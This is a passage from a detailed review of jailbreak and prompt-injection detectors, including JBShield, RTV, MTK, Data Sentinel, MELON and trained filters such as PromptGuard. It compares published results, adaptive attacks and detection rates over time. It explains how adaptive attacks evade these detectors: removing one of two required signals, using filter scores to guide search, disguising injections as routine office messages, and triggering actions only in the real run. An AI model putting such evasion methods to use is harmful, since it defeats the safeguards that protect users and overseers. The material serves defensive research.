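JBShield looks for jailbreaks in the numbers a language model computes while processing a prompt, so it needs access to the model's internals. It can judge a prompt before the model answers, whereas JailGuard needs eight answers. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) reported in *JBShield* that it nearly eliminated successful attacks on several open models, including attacks designed with JBShield in mind. A year later, another team got past it about half the time.

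### Directions inside the model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (Llama-3-8B has 32). Each layer turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden activation. The last token's activation is a convenient summary of the whole prompt because the model uses it to generate the first word of its answer.

A list of numbers can be treated as a point in space, and some concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. To find the refusal direction at layer *l*, researchers average the last-token activations of a set of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

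$$r_l=\mu_l^{\text{harmful}}-\mu_l^{\text{harmless}}$$

Derya and Sunar (2026) report in *Revisiting JBShield* that Arditi and colleagues tested this direction on 13 open chat models in 2024. Adding it to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. The direction therefore helps cause refusals rather than just accompanying them.

### The two-part test

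JBShield uses two directions in the model's activation space. The "toxic concept" separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak concept" separates jailbreaks from plainly worded harmful requests of the same kind. To find the toxic concept, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues randomly paired 30 harmful prompts with 30 harmless ones, subtracted the activations in each pair, and computed the direction that best accounts for the differences.

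They then looked up which words each direction matched most closely. In the model Mistral-7B, the toxic concept matched "caution" and "warning", while the jailbreak concepts for several attacks matched "sure", "yes" or "understood". They concluded that a jailbreak leaves the toxic concept active in the model but adds a push to comply that outweighs it. The word lists are only suggestive, since some were mostly gibberish.

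To check a prompt, JBShield does the following:

1. At the layer where harmful and harmless prompts differ most, it subtracts the average harmless activation from the prompt's activation. It then computes the cosine similarity $s_t$ between the result and the toxic concept.
2. At the layer where jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts differ most, it subtracts the average harmful activation and computes the similarity $s_j$ to the jailbreak concept.
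3. It flags the prompt if both scores reach their thresholds:

$$s_t\ge T_t \quad\text{and}\quad s_j\ge T_j$$

A second component, for mitigation, strengthens the toxic concept in the model's activations and weakens the jailbreak concept, so that the model generates the refusal itself.

Requiring both concepts should reduce false alarms, because a harmless role-play may activate the jailbreak concept but shouldn't activate the toxic one. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tested this by putting harmless content into 850 role-play jailbreaks. JBShield flagged 23 of them on Llama-2 and 57 on Llama-3, but 692 on Mistral-7B and 686 on Vicuna-13B. On Mistral and Vicuna, the toxic test apparently responded to the role-play itself.

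Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tested JBShield on five open models against nine kinds of attack, using equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. It classified 95% of prompts correctly on average, and its mitigation part cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. These results assume that the defender already has examples of each kind of attack, because the researchers calibrated JBShield separately for each kind, using 30 examples.

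They also ran three adaptive attacks, with 50 prompts per attack on each model. None succeeded on Llama-3-8B, and the highest success rate on any model was 18%.

### The attack on JBShield

Derya and Sunar gave their attacker white-box access to both Llama-3-8B and JBShield, including JBShield's directions and thresholds. The attacker could run up to 600 search steps on each of 100 harmful requests. Derya and Sunar calibrated JBShield on GCG attacks, the same family as their own, so the defender had relevant examples.

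Among the 88 requests for which the search produced a candidate prompt, the best version of the attack succeeded 53.4% of the time against the detection part and 30.7% against the mitigation part. Of all 100 requests, 47 led to a harmful answer that JBShield didn't flag, and 27 led to one despite the mitigation. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt didn't stop the attack, which still succeeded 43.6% to 64.1% of the time against the detection part and up to 38.0% against the mitigation part.

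Chance can't explain the difference from the original 0%, because 50 attempts would rarely all fail if an attack's true success rate were above about 6%. The original adaptive attacks were weaker. Derya and Sunar found no public code for those attacks and couldn't repeat them from the JBShield paper, which doesn't describe them in detail.

The two-part rule is JBShield's main weakness. All 88 candidate prompts activated the jailbreak concept, but none activated the toxic concept strongly enough to reach its threshold, so JBShield passed them all. Requiring both signs reduces false alarms, but an attacker then has to remove only one. Flagging prompts that show either sign would close this gap but also block harmless role-plays.

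The mitigation part probably did better because it doesn't depend on the two-part rule. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues write that it starts only when JBShield detects a jailbreak. If so, it would have done nothing to these prompts. But Derya and Sunar describe it as two separate corrections, one for each concept. On their account, the jailbreak concept still triggered its own correction, which would explain why the success rate fell from 53.4% to 30.7%.

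JBShield also measures each concept at only one layer, so the attacker has to change only one reading. The other layers still held traces of the attack. At layer 18, the attack prompts' similarity to the refusal direction was between the values for harmless and harmful prompts. By layer 32, it had moved towards the value for harmful prompts.

### RTV: fifteen readings instead of two

Derya and Sunar used these traces to build a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). For each of the last five tokens, RTV computes the cosine similarity between the token's activation and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32. These 15 numbers form a profile, $\mathbf f(x)$, of the prompt *x*.

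RTV then measures how unusual the profile is, using the Mahalanobis distance from the average profile μ of a group of ordinary prompts:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{\boldsymbol\delta^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\boldsymbol\delta},\qquad \boldsymbol\delta=\mathbf f(x)-\boldsymbol\mu$$

Here δ lists how far each of the 15 numbers is from the group's average. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number varies within the group and which numbers vary together. Suppose a profile has only two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt that is 0.1 above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03. A prompt that is 0.1 above average on one and 0.1 below on the other has a distance of 4.47. The second distance is larger because that prompt breaks the usual pattern, even though both prompts are equally far from the average in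 ordinary distance.

RTV measures a prompt's distance to a group of 100 harmless prompts and to a group of 100 plainly harmful ones, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. A plainly harmful request should therefore pass, leaving the model to refuse it. RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks.

RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 on 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. It caught all of them at a 5% false positive rate, and 81% of them at a 1% rate. The 5% is an average over harmless and harmful ordinary prompts. In one test, RTV flagged 7 of 100 harmless prompts and 3 of 100 harmful ones.

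This is a fairly easy test, because Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying this attack. It also gives little support to their view that several layers are much better than one. Layer 18 alone gave an AUROC of 0.992 and caught 97.6% of the attacks. Using five tokens made more difference, since the three layers caught 92.7% with the last token alone.

RTV did less well on some older attacks. It caught all 50 examples of each of five kinds of attack, but only 88% of GCG attacks, 72% of AutoDAN's role-plays and 58% of PAIR's readable prompts. Derya and Sunar set these figures beside JBShield's 98%, 97% and 77%, but the two sets aren't directly comparable, because JBShield's figures are its original accuracies, which include harmless prompts, and it had been given examples of each attack.

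### What Derya and Sunar's own test can show

Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV themselves, giving the attacker full knowledge of its design, calibration data and threshold. They tried two attacks on 100 requests each, again with a limit of 600 search steps. One succeeded 4% of the time and the other 7%.

They report that the stronger attack, used on RTV, took 13 times as many search steps per request as the attack on JBShield, an average of 514.5 compared with 39.6. These averages don't seem to cover the same runs, because the lower one appears to leave out the 12 of 100 requests for which the attack on JBShield failed to produce a prompt. If those runs used all 600 steps, they alone would bring the average over 100 requests to at least 72. Including them would raise the average to about 107, and the attack on RTV would then have taken about five times as many steps. The fall in successes,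 from 47 requests in 100 to 7, is better evidence that RTV is harder to beat.

Their explanation for that fall is less convincing. They argue that the attacker's two goals conflict, because weakening the model's refusal moves a prompt's profile away from the harmless one. But they define the refusal direction as running from the harmless average to the harmful one, so weakening refusal should make a prompt look more harmless along that direction. It may just be hard to get all 15 numbers right at once, in which case a better search could help.

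The 7% is therefore a minimum for what a white-box attacker can achieve. A detector's developers have less reason than outsiders to keep looking for an attack that works, and their attacks may share the design's assumptions. JBShield's 0% also came from its developers' own tests. Derya and Sunar's test is more informative because they describe their attacks and search budget, so others can try to improve on them. But it used only one model and one search method. Both attacks also tried to imitate harmless prompts, although RTV also passes anything that resembles an ordinary harmful request.

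Derya and Sunar acknowledge that Bailey and colleagues had already beaten detectors that apply the Mahalanobis distance to the activations themselves. That attack worked directly on the model's embeddings, which an ordinary user can't do by typing a prompt. It is an open question whether RTV would withstand it.

### Following a prompt through every layer

MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics) also replaces the single reading with a series, but takes one reading from every layer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, start from a reference set of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer, MTK ranks all 1,600 prompts by how close their activations are to those of the prompt being checked, then records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. This average is 5.5 if the ten nearest reference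 prompts are all harmless, and at least 25.5 if 20 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one.

A harmless prompt should stay close to other harmless prompts in every layer. A jailbreak typically starts nearer the harmful prompts and moves towards the harmless ones in later layers, as the model shifts towards answering. A standard anomaly detector, trained only on harmless prompts, flags unusual sequences. MTK's AUROC averaged 0.94 across ten attacks and four models.

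Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on MTK and on four earlier detectors that use the model's activations or gradients. They left out JBShield because it needs examples of jailbreaks. In the table, "evaded and worked" is their estimate of the share of attacks that both got past the detector and jailbroke the model.

| Detector | Llama-2: flagged | Llama-2: evaded and worked | Vicuna: flagged | Vicuna: evaded and worked |
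|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

MTK did much better, but the attacks on it were less direct. A position in a sorted list changes in jumps, so an attacker can't compute which small change would improve it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used three substitute goals, such as moving the prompt's activations towards harmless references and away from harmful ones. A better-chosen goal might make the attack more effective, as it did in Carlini and Wagner's second attack on the dropout detector.

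The estimates for MTK are also uncertain. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues multiplied the share of attacks that jailbroke the model by the share that MTK missed. This assumes that the attacks MTK misses work as often as the ones it catches. If they work more often, up to 24% of the attacks on Llama-2 could have both evaded MTK and jailbroken the model.

The sample may also have been small. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested their main attack on Llama-2 at nine settings, and all nine detection rates are multiples of 1/21 after rounding. That would be an unlikely coincidence unless they used about 21 prompts per setting, or a small multiple of that, although they describe test sets with 500 attacks. With 21 prompts, the 76% in the table would be 16 detections, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

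Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK also flags far more harmless prompts from real users than its threshold is meant to allow. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that it flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for a bomb-shaped cake, but they took those prompts from the same benchmark as a quarter of MTK's harmless references.

When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tightened MTK's threshold to lower its false positive rate from 5% to 0.1%, the share of ordinary GCG attacks it caught fell from 93% to 19%. If one request in 1,000 were such an attack, about one flag in six would be correct at the stricter threshold, compared with one in 55 at the looser one.

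## Detectors among twelve defences re-tested in 2025

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, reports attacks on twelve defences, six of them detectors, whereas Derya and Sunar attacked only one detector. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested whether the defences would withstand attackers who adapted to them. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed collections of attacks or general-purpose searches not tailored to the defence.

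The team tested all six detectors on prompt injection, not on jailbreaks. A jailbreak detector can look for signs of a harmful request, but an instruction planted in a web page may ask for something as ordinary as sending an email, which does harm only because the user didn't want it. The results are therefore direct evidence about prompt injection detectors but weaker evidence about jailbreak detectors. The team also attacked two jailbreak defences that aren't detectors, one that adds protective text to each prompt and one that retrains the model, with success rates of 96% to 100%.

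### How the attackers searched

Every attack repeated the same cycle of proposing inputs, scoring the results, keeping the most promising inputs and using them to propose better ones. The team ran this cycle in four ways:

- Gradient search, using GCG. The team considers it unreliable for text and used it only against one of the jailbreak defences.
- Reinforcement learning. A language model without safety training writes an input, sees the system's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After many such sessions, training adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever scored well. The team used this against Data Sentinel.
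- Evolutionary search. The program keeps a pool of candidate texts, and Gemini-2.5 Pro rewrites the promising ones, eight at a time, after reading how they fared. Another model grades each attempt from 1 to 10. The team used this against the other five detectors.
- People. More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The paper considers attackers whose access ranges from white-box to seeing only the final output. It also assumes they have plenty of computing power, because the team wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how little computing that would take. The team argues that a defence that a cluster of graphics cards can break in a day isn't secure in the way a cipher is.

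The team tested five of the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a language model acts as an agent and uses tools such as email and a calendar. Each scenario combines a user's task with an attacker's task hidden in the material the agent reads. The evolutionary search had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 scenarios. The attack success rates below are the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt made the agent carry out the attacker's task, so they are much higher than the share of individual attempts that worked.

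At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of defence and model that both people and the evolutionary search had tried, while the search succeeded on 69%. This compares hundreds of people with one run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

### Filters trained on known attacks

Four of the six detectors are trained filters: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Model Armor's design is secret. The other three adapt a small language model from the BERT family, which converts a text into numbers but doesn't write answers. A final layer turns these numbers into a probability that the text is an attack. The developers train the whole network on texts labelled as harmless or as attacks, adjusting its weights until the probabilities match the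 labels. The user chooses the probability at which the filter blocks a text. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), for example, PromptGuard blocks anything that scores 0.9 or more. The three differ mainly in size and training data. According to *SpanGuard* (2026), PIGuard's developers also designed it to raise fewer false alarms.

These filters take little compute to run because they don't need an answer from the protected model. But they are trained on past attacks, and new attacks may not resemble those.

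The table gives the results on AgentDojo. The last row is MELON, a different kind of detector. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark. All columns except the last are for agents running on Gemini-2.5 Pro.

| Detector | Harmless tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Search succeeded, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
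| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The search beat three of the four trained filters in at least 90% of scenarios on Gemini-2.5 Pro. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of attempts was 13 without a detector and between 21 and 46 with a trained filter.

The adaptive attack's 94% success rate against PromptGuard is weak evidence of the effect of adaptation, because the filter hardly stopped the fixed attack. That attack worked in about 21 of the 80 scenarios with PromptGuard and 24 without it. PIGuard is a better example because it stopped the fixed attack every time, yet the adaptive search still succeeded in 71% of scenarios.

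PIGuard also reduced the number of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks that Gemini-2.5 Pro completed, from 72 without a detector to 38. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate. Blocking a lot isn't enough to stop attacks, though. Attacks succeeded against Protect AI's filter in 90% of scenarios, even though it reduced the number of completed tasks by the same amount.

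During these searches, the attacker saw each filter's score as well as its verdict. The score shows which changes to keep. If the threshold is 0.9, a text that scores 0.99 and a rewrite that scores 0.91 are both flagged, so an attacker who sees only verdicts can't tell that the rewrite helped. People attacking a finished product would normally learn, at most, that it had blocked them, so the attacker in these tests was better informed than many real ones.

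The assumption that attackers can see a filter's scores is more generous to them for Model Armor, which is proprietary, than for Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Attackers don't seem to need the scores, though, because participants in the contest beat PromptGuard and Protect AI's filter without knowing that a defence might be present.

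The contest can't show how much the filters helped. On Gemini-2.5 Flash, 23.8% of attempts succeeded with PromptGuard in place, compared with 9.3% without it. The difference probably reflects who took part, how hard they tried and what they had learned from other challenges.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the filters' failures to how ordinary the successful attacks looked. Many read like routine office messages and did not obviously try to override the user's instructions. A calendar entry that asks whoever changes a meeting to notify the organiser, for example, could be a genuine office rule or an attack, and a filter that reads only the entry cannot distinguish the two. If the rule and the attack get the same score, any threshold passes both or flags both. Lowering the threshold to catch more of these attacks would therefore block more genuine messages, and the fall in completed tasks shows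 that some of the filters were already blocking too many.

The team still thinks detectors are worth having as one part of a defence, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks and are easy to add.

### Data Sentinel: a test with a secret answer

Data Sentinel gives a language model a simple task, adds the suspicious text and checks whether the text distracts the model. It doesn't look for the features of past attacks. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) asked the model to repeat a random seven-letter key once and ignore everything after it. If the output contains the key, the text passes. Otherwise, the model has presumably followed an instruction in the text, and the detector flags the text.

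An earlier detector did this with an ordinary language model. Liu and colleagues trained the model to be easier to distract, so that even a weak injected instruction would make it forget the key. The training sets an attacker against the detector:

$$\min_g\Big[\max_{x_c}\big(-\ell_{\text{key}}(x_c)-\alpha\,\ell_{\text{task}}(x_c)\big)+\beta\,\ell_{\text{key}}(x)\Big]$$

Here *g* is the detection model, *x* a clean text and $x_c$ a text with an injected instruction. The term $\ell_{\text{key}}$ is low when the detection model repeats the key, and $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is low when the protected model carries out the attacker's task. The weights α and β balance the goals. The simulated attacker, in the inner brackets, searches for a text that hijacks the protected model while *g* still repeats the key. Training then changes *g* so that it no longer repeats the key for this text but still does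 for clean ones. The two steps alternate for three rounds.

In its developers' tests, Data Sentinel flagged at most 1% of clean texts for any of seven kinds of task, and missed at most 7% of nine kinds of existing attack. Liu and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, including a white-box search with access to everything except the key. The detector missed at most 6% of these, except when the user's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), where it missed 87%. Liu and colleagues say this is because the attacker then needs only an ordinary adversarial example, not an injected instruction.

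Nasr and colleagues used two tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection, and the attacker had to make the model do one when the user had asked for the other. An attack trained with reinforcement learning got past Data Sentinel every time, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The example they print still contains instructions, but it works by redefining the task so that the change looks like a clarification. The attack's success contradicts Liu and colleagues' conclusion that their detector stays effective as long as the attacker's task differs from the user's.

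The most likely explanation is the strength of the search. The simulated attacker in training took only ten GCG steps per round and the white-box test took 50, whereas GCG normally takes 500. The successful attack produced readable text, had access to the method section of the Data Sentinel paper, and improved through repeated training. At first the system refused all of the attack's attempts. The attack then found a few inputs that partly worked, and soon afterwards settled on one that worked reliably. A tester who stopped during the early failures would have reported that Data Sentinel was robust.

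### MELON: running the agent twice

Of the twelve defences, MELON is the most similar to JailGuard, because both run the protected model more than once and compare the results. JailGuard flags an input when the answers differ too much, whereas MELON flags it when two runs do the same thing.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the idea that an agent's actions should depend on what the user asked for. If an injected instruction has taken over, the agent will act the same way whatever the user's request was. Each time the agent has read something and is about to act, MELON does the following:

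1. It lets the agent choose its next tool calls, such as sending an email, but doesn't carry them out yet.
2. It runs the model again on the same material, with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as summarising the content and following any instructions in it.
3. It stores the tool calls from this second run. An attack may surface earlier in the second run, which has no user's task to finish first, so MELON keeps the calls from previous steps too.
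4. It turns each call into a short description, embeds it and computes cosine similarities. If any call from the real run has a similarity above 0.8 to a stored one, MELON stops the agent.

Suppose a user asks who is coming to a meeting, and the calendar entry contains an injected instruction to email a stranger. A hijacked agent sends the email in both runs, so MELON stops it. If the entry is clean, the second run only writes a summary, and MELON finds no matching action.

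In its developers' tests on GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four fixed attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. It doubled the number of model calls and flagged 9 of 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these requests are dangerous and that MELON was right to stop them. That is a reasonable security policy, but users would lose the feature. MELON watches only tool calls. Of 66 missed attacks that the developers examined, 73% had reached their goal through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

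The paper's full title calls MELON "provable". The proof concerns a version that averages the results of *n* different neutral requests. If the similarity between real and neutral runs averages μ for some attack, and the threshold θ is lower than μ, the chance of missing that attack is at most

$$\exp\big(-2n(\mu-\theta)^2\big)$$

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 neutral requests, the bound is about 0.03%. It covers only attacks whose average similarity is above the threshold, and an attacker can choose one that falls below it. For a text that triggers the harmful action only in the real run, μ is close to zero, so the bound doesn't apply.

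Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama-3.3-70B without any information about MELON, because some of the texts it tried happened to work only in the real run. Once the attacker model had the paper and the code, it quickly learned to produce such texts on purpose and succeeded in 95%. Keeping MELON's design secret would therefore have helped only somewhat.

MELON may still have made attacks harder for human attackers. Contestants' success rate per attempt fell on five of the six models when MELON was in place, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%, though they still beat it 69 times. With PromptGuard, the success rate rose on five of six models.

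The team didn't test JailGuard, and these results don't transfer directly to it. An attack on MELON has to behave differently under one predictable change, the neutral request, whereas an attack on JailGuard has to get similar harmful answers under random changes to its own wording, which may be harder. But the developers of both detectors found a difference in behaviour on existing attacks and relied on it to hold for new ones.

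### A study that found most jailbreaks detectable

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about filters. They took harmful requests from five benchmarks, removed near-duplicates, kept 417 and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, such as a history of bomb technology for a request to build a bomb. They disguised the harmful requests with ten published jailbreak methods, sent them to seven models and ran six filters over the traffic. Five filters checked both the prompt and the answer, while the sixth, GradSafe, checked only the prompt.

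The table shows how often each filter flagged the plain requests and how many disguised requests got past it when the model was Mistral-7B. TAP is an automated attack that repeatedly rewords a request, and CodeChameleon hides the request in a programming task.

| Filter | Plain harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | TAP attacks that passed | CodeChameleon attacks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
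| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 28% | 64% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 8% | 20% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 55% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 11% | 100% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 1% | 0% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly all of the jailbreaks. The 2024 version of PromptGuard would be enough to make that true, but it also flagged every harmless request. Liu and colleagues similarly found that this version flagged between 60% and 100% of clean texts, depending on the task. Nasr and colleagues' contest used its successor, PromptGuard-2, which has almost the opposite problem.

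The conclusion holds without PromptGuard because of the results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that Xin and colleagues simply prompted to judge the text. At most 9% of the disguised requests got past o3 for any combination of attack and model. It flagged 14% of the harmless requests, but these were chosen to resemble harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower. It cost about one cent and took about seven seconds per conversation, compared with 0.03 seconds for LlamaGuard.

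Xin and colleagues also report that attacks which evade filters tend to be less effective. On Mistral-7B, the most successful method worked 99% of the time without a filter, but none of its attempts passed OpenAI's moderation service. CodeChameleon passed it 64% of the time but worked only 42% of the time. The pass rate includes failed attacks, and the harmless answers they produce should pass an output filter. CodeChameleon's pass rate may therefore be high partly because many of its attacks failed.

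### Why the conclusions differ

In their main test, Xin and colleagues measured how well filters catch existing jailbreaks, using attacks designed to beat language models rather than filters. One of the ten methods is called Adaptive Attacks, but it adapts to the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues measured whether a determined attacker could find a new input that passes the detector. Their search could use the detector's outputs to adjust its attempts, and it needed only one success in up to 800 attempts.

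Some of the gap between the two papers may also come from the kind of attack, and so might remain even if both used equally determined attackers. A successful jailbreak normally ends with harmful text in the model's answer, which an output filter can look for even if the prompt was well disguised. An injected instruction to send an email may leave nothing harmful in either the prompt or the answer.

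A smaller experiment by Xin and colleagues suggests how much adaptation matters for jailbreaks. They ran TAP against Mistral-7B, with OpenAI's moderation service checking the answers. Ordinary TAP stops as soon as the model gives a harmful answer, but the adaptive version continues until a harmful answer also passes the filter.

| Attack | Success rate | Average rounds of search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TAP, no filter | 97.6% | – |
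| Ordinary TAP, with filter | 28.4% | 2.03 |
| Adaptive TAP, with filter | 88.3% | 3.42 |

The filter cut the attack's success rate by 69 percentage points, and adapting the attack restored 60 of them. The attacker needed only the filter's verdict, not its score. Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that filters make jailbreaking require more effort. That is true, but the attack needed on average less than one and a half extra rounds of search. The result also weakens their claim that stealthy attacks are less effective. That claim compares different attack methods, whereas here a single method was adapted to evade the filter and kept most of its effectiveness.

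This preliminary test covered one filter, OpenAI's moderation service, which let through far more of the existing jailbreaks than o3 did. Neither team tried an adaptive attack on o3.

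## JailbreaksOverTime: detectors facing attacks they were not built on

Adaptive TAP beat OpenAI's moderation service by rewording each request until the filter let the answer through. A detector can also fail against attackers who don't know it exists, because their jailbreaks differ from the ones it was trained on. A detector that handles unfamiliar attacks well may still have a weakness that an adaptive search would find quickly.

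Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how fast a detector goes out of date. They assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it, so their results apply only to unfamiliar attacks.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

The study covers jailbreaks that people write by hand and send in a single message. Each puts a harmful request inside a wrapper, such as a role-play in which the model has no rules. The same wrapper works with many requests, so people can copy it and pass it on.

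Privacy rules keep researchers from using the traffic of commercial chatbots, so Piet and colleagues assembled a substitute covering late February to late December 2023. It has three sources:

- JailbreakChat, a website where people posted wrappers and voted on them, supplied 3,000 jailbreaks.
- JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar places, supplied 900 after the researchers had relabelled it, largely by hand.
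- WildChat, a log of real conversations with a public chatbot, supplied 19,650 harmless prompts.

Most of the wrappers came without a request. The researchers gave each one a different harmful request, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising requests.

JailbreakChat recorded votes but not use, so Piet and colleagues simulated use. They reconstructed daily vote counts for 76 wrappers from 188 archived copies of the site, then drew ten wrappers for each day. On average, half the draws imitated novices, who choose a wrapper in proportion to its total votes, and half imitated experienced users, who choose in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. For example, if the only two wrappers were an older one with 300 votes that gains 10 a day and a newer one with 100 votes that gains 30, a novice would pick the older one 75% of the time and an experienced user 25% of the time. The dates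 therefore reflect real changes in popularity, but about three-quarters of the jailbreaks depend on a guess about how popularity relates to use.

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, on the first month of data to classify prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. They then left this detector unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

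That is a large relative rise, but it may come from very few wrappers. At ten draws a day, four weeks include 280 JailbreakChat prompts, and 5.5% of those is about 15. One or two popular wrappers that the detector handles badly could account for all of them. Old wrappers also stayed in circulation, so the 5.5% covers both attacks the detector had seen in training and ones it hadn't.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

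A developer could keep a detector current by having people label new prompts every week, but this is expensive. Piet and colleagues tried letting the detector label them instead:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the developer trains a detector on them.
2. The detector labels every prompt that arrives in the following week.
3. The developer adds these prompts to the training set, treating the detector's labels as correct.
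4. The developer trains a new detector on everything collected so far, uses it for the next week and repeats the process.

This can work if jailbreaks change gradually. The detector flags a new wrapper that still resembles the old ones, and that wrapper becomes a training example that helps the next detector recognise wrappers that differ slightly more from the old ones. With weekly retraining, the detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for the fixed detector. Having people label every prompt gave the same 99.7%.

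The table shows detection rates at a looser false positive rate of 1%, including set-ups in which the method did badly.

| Detector and starting labels | Retrained | Fixed detector | Human labels | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, one month | Weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, one week | Weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, one week | Monthly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 96.7% |
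| Llama-3.2-3B, one week | Every two months | 98.0% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| TinyLlama (a smaller model), one month | Weekly | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Llama with only its final layer trained, one month | Weekly | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

In four of the six rows, retraining on the detector's own labels did worse than not retraining. A jailbreak that the detector misses is labeled harmless in the training set, so the next detector learns to pass others like it. Piet and colleagues also tried to reduce computation by retraining only on the half of the prompts the detector was least sure about. Those are the prompts it is most likely to mislabel, and the detection rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%.

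Small differences in the table could be chance, because only the first row averages several runs, and even there the fixed detector's 98.0% is uncertain by two points either way. But every set-up reached at least 99.7% with human labels, which suggests that wrong labels, rather than retraining itself, lowered the other results.

The dataset's mix of prompts also favours self-labelling. About 17% are jailbreaks, so at a false positive rate of 0.1%, nearly every prompt the detector labels as a jailbreak is one. If only one request in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about half of the prompts the same detector labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless, and those errors would go into the next training set. An attacker who knew about the retraining could also try to corrupt it by sending many jailbreaks that the detector misses, which the study's assumptions don't cover.

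### The active monitor: trying the wrapper on other requests

Self-labelling can't cope with a jailbreak that looks nothing like earlier ones. For these, Piet and colleagues built an active monitor, which disregards the wording of a wrapper and tests its effect:

1. The protected model answers the prompt, and OpenAI's moderation service checks the answer. If the service finds no harm, the monitor goes no further.
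2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, separates the wrapper from the request. It did this correctly in 95% of test cases.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into the wrapper, one at a time. The researchers chose requests for ten different kinds of harm, all of which two open models consistently refused when asked plainly.
4. A small open model, Mistral-7B, answers each one, and the moderation service identifies any harm in the answer and its kind.
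5. The monitor flags the prompt if the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm.

The monitor counts kinds of harm rather than harmful answers because some prompts are long stories written for a single harmful purpose. If the monitor places a new request inside such a story, the model may continue the story instead of answering the request. All ten answers are then harmful in the same way, so the score is only 1. If the wrapper doesn't work, the model refuses and the score is 0. An effective wrapper can score up to 10.

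JailGuard flags prompts whose answers change when it alters the wording, whereas the active monitor flags wrappers that keep working when it changes the request inside them.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all attempts. The lower figure includes attempts that the monitor's first step discards because the answer was harmless. Some of those attempts used weak jailbreak wrappers, but others used effective wrappers around mild requests. Piet and colleagues expect the monitor to catch an effective wrapper soon afterwards, when somebody uses it for a more harmful request.

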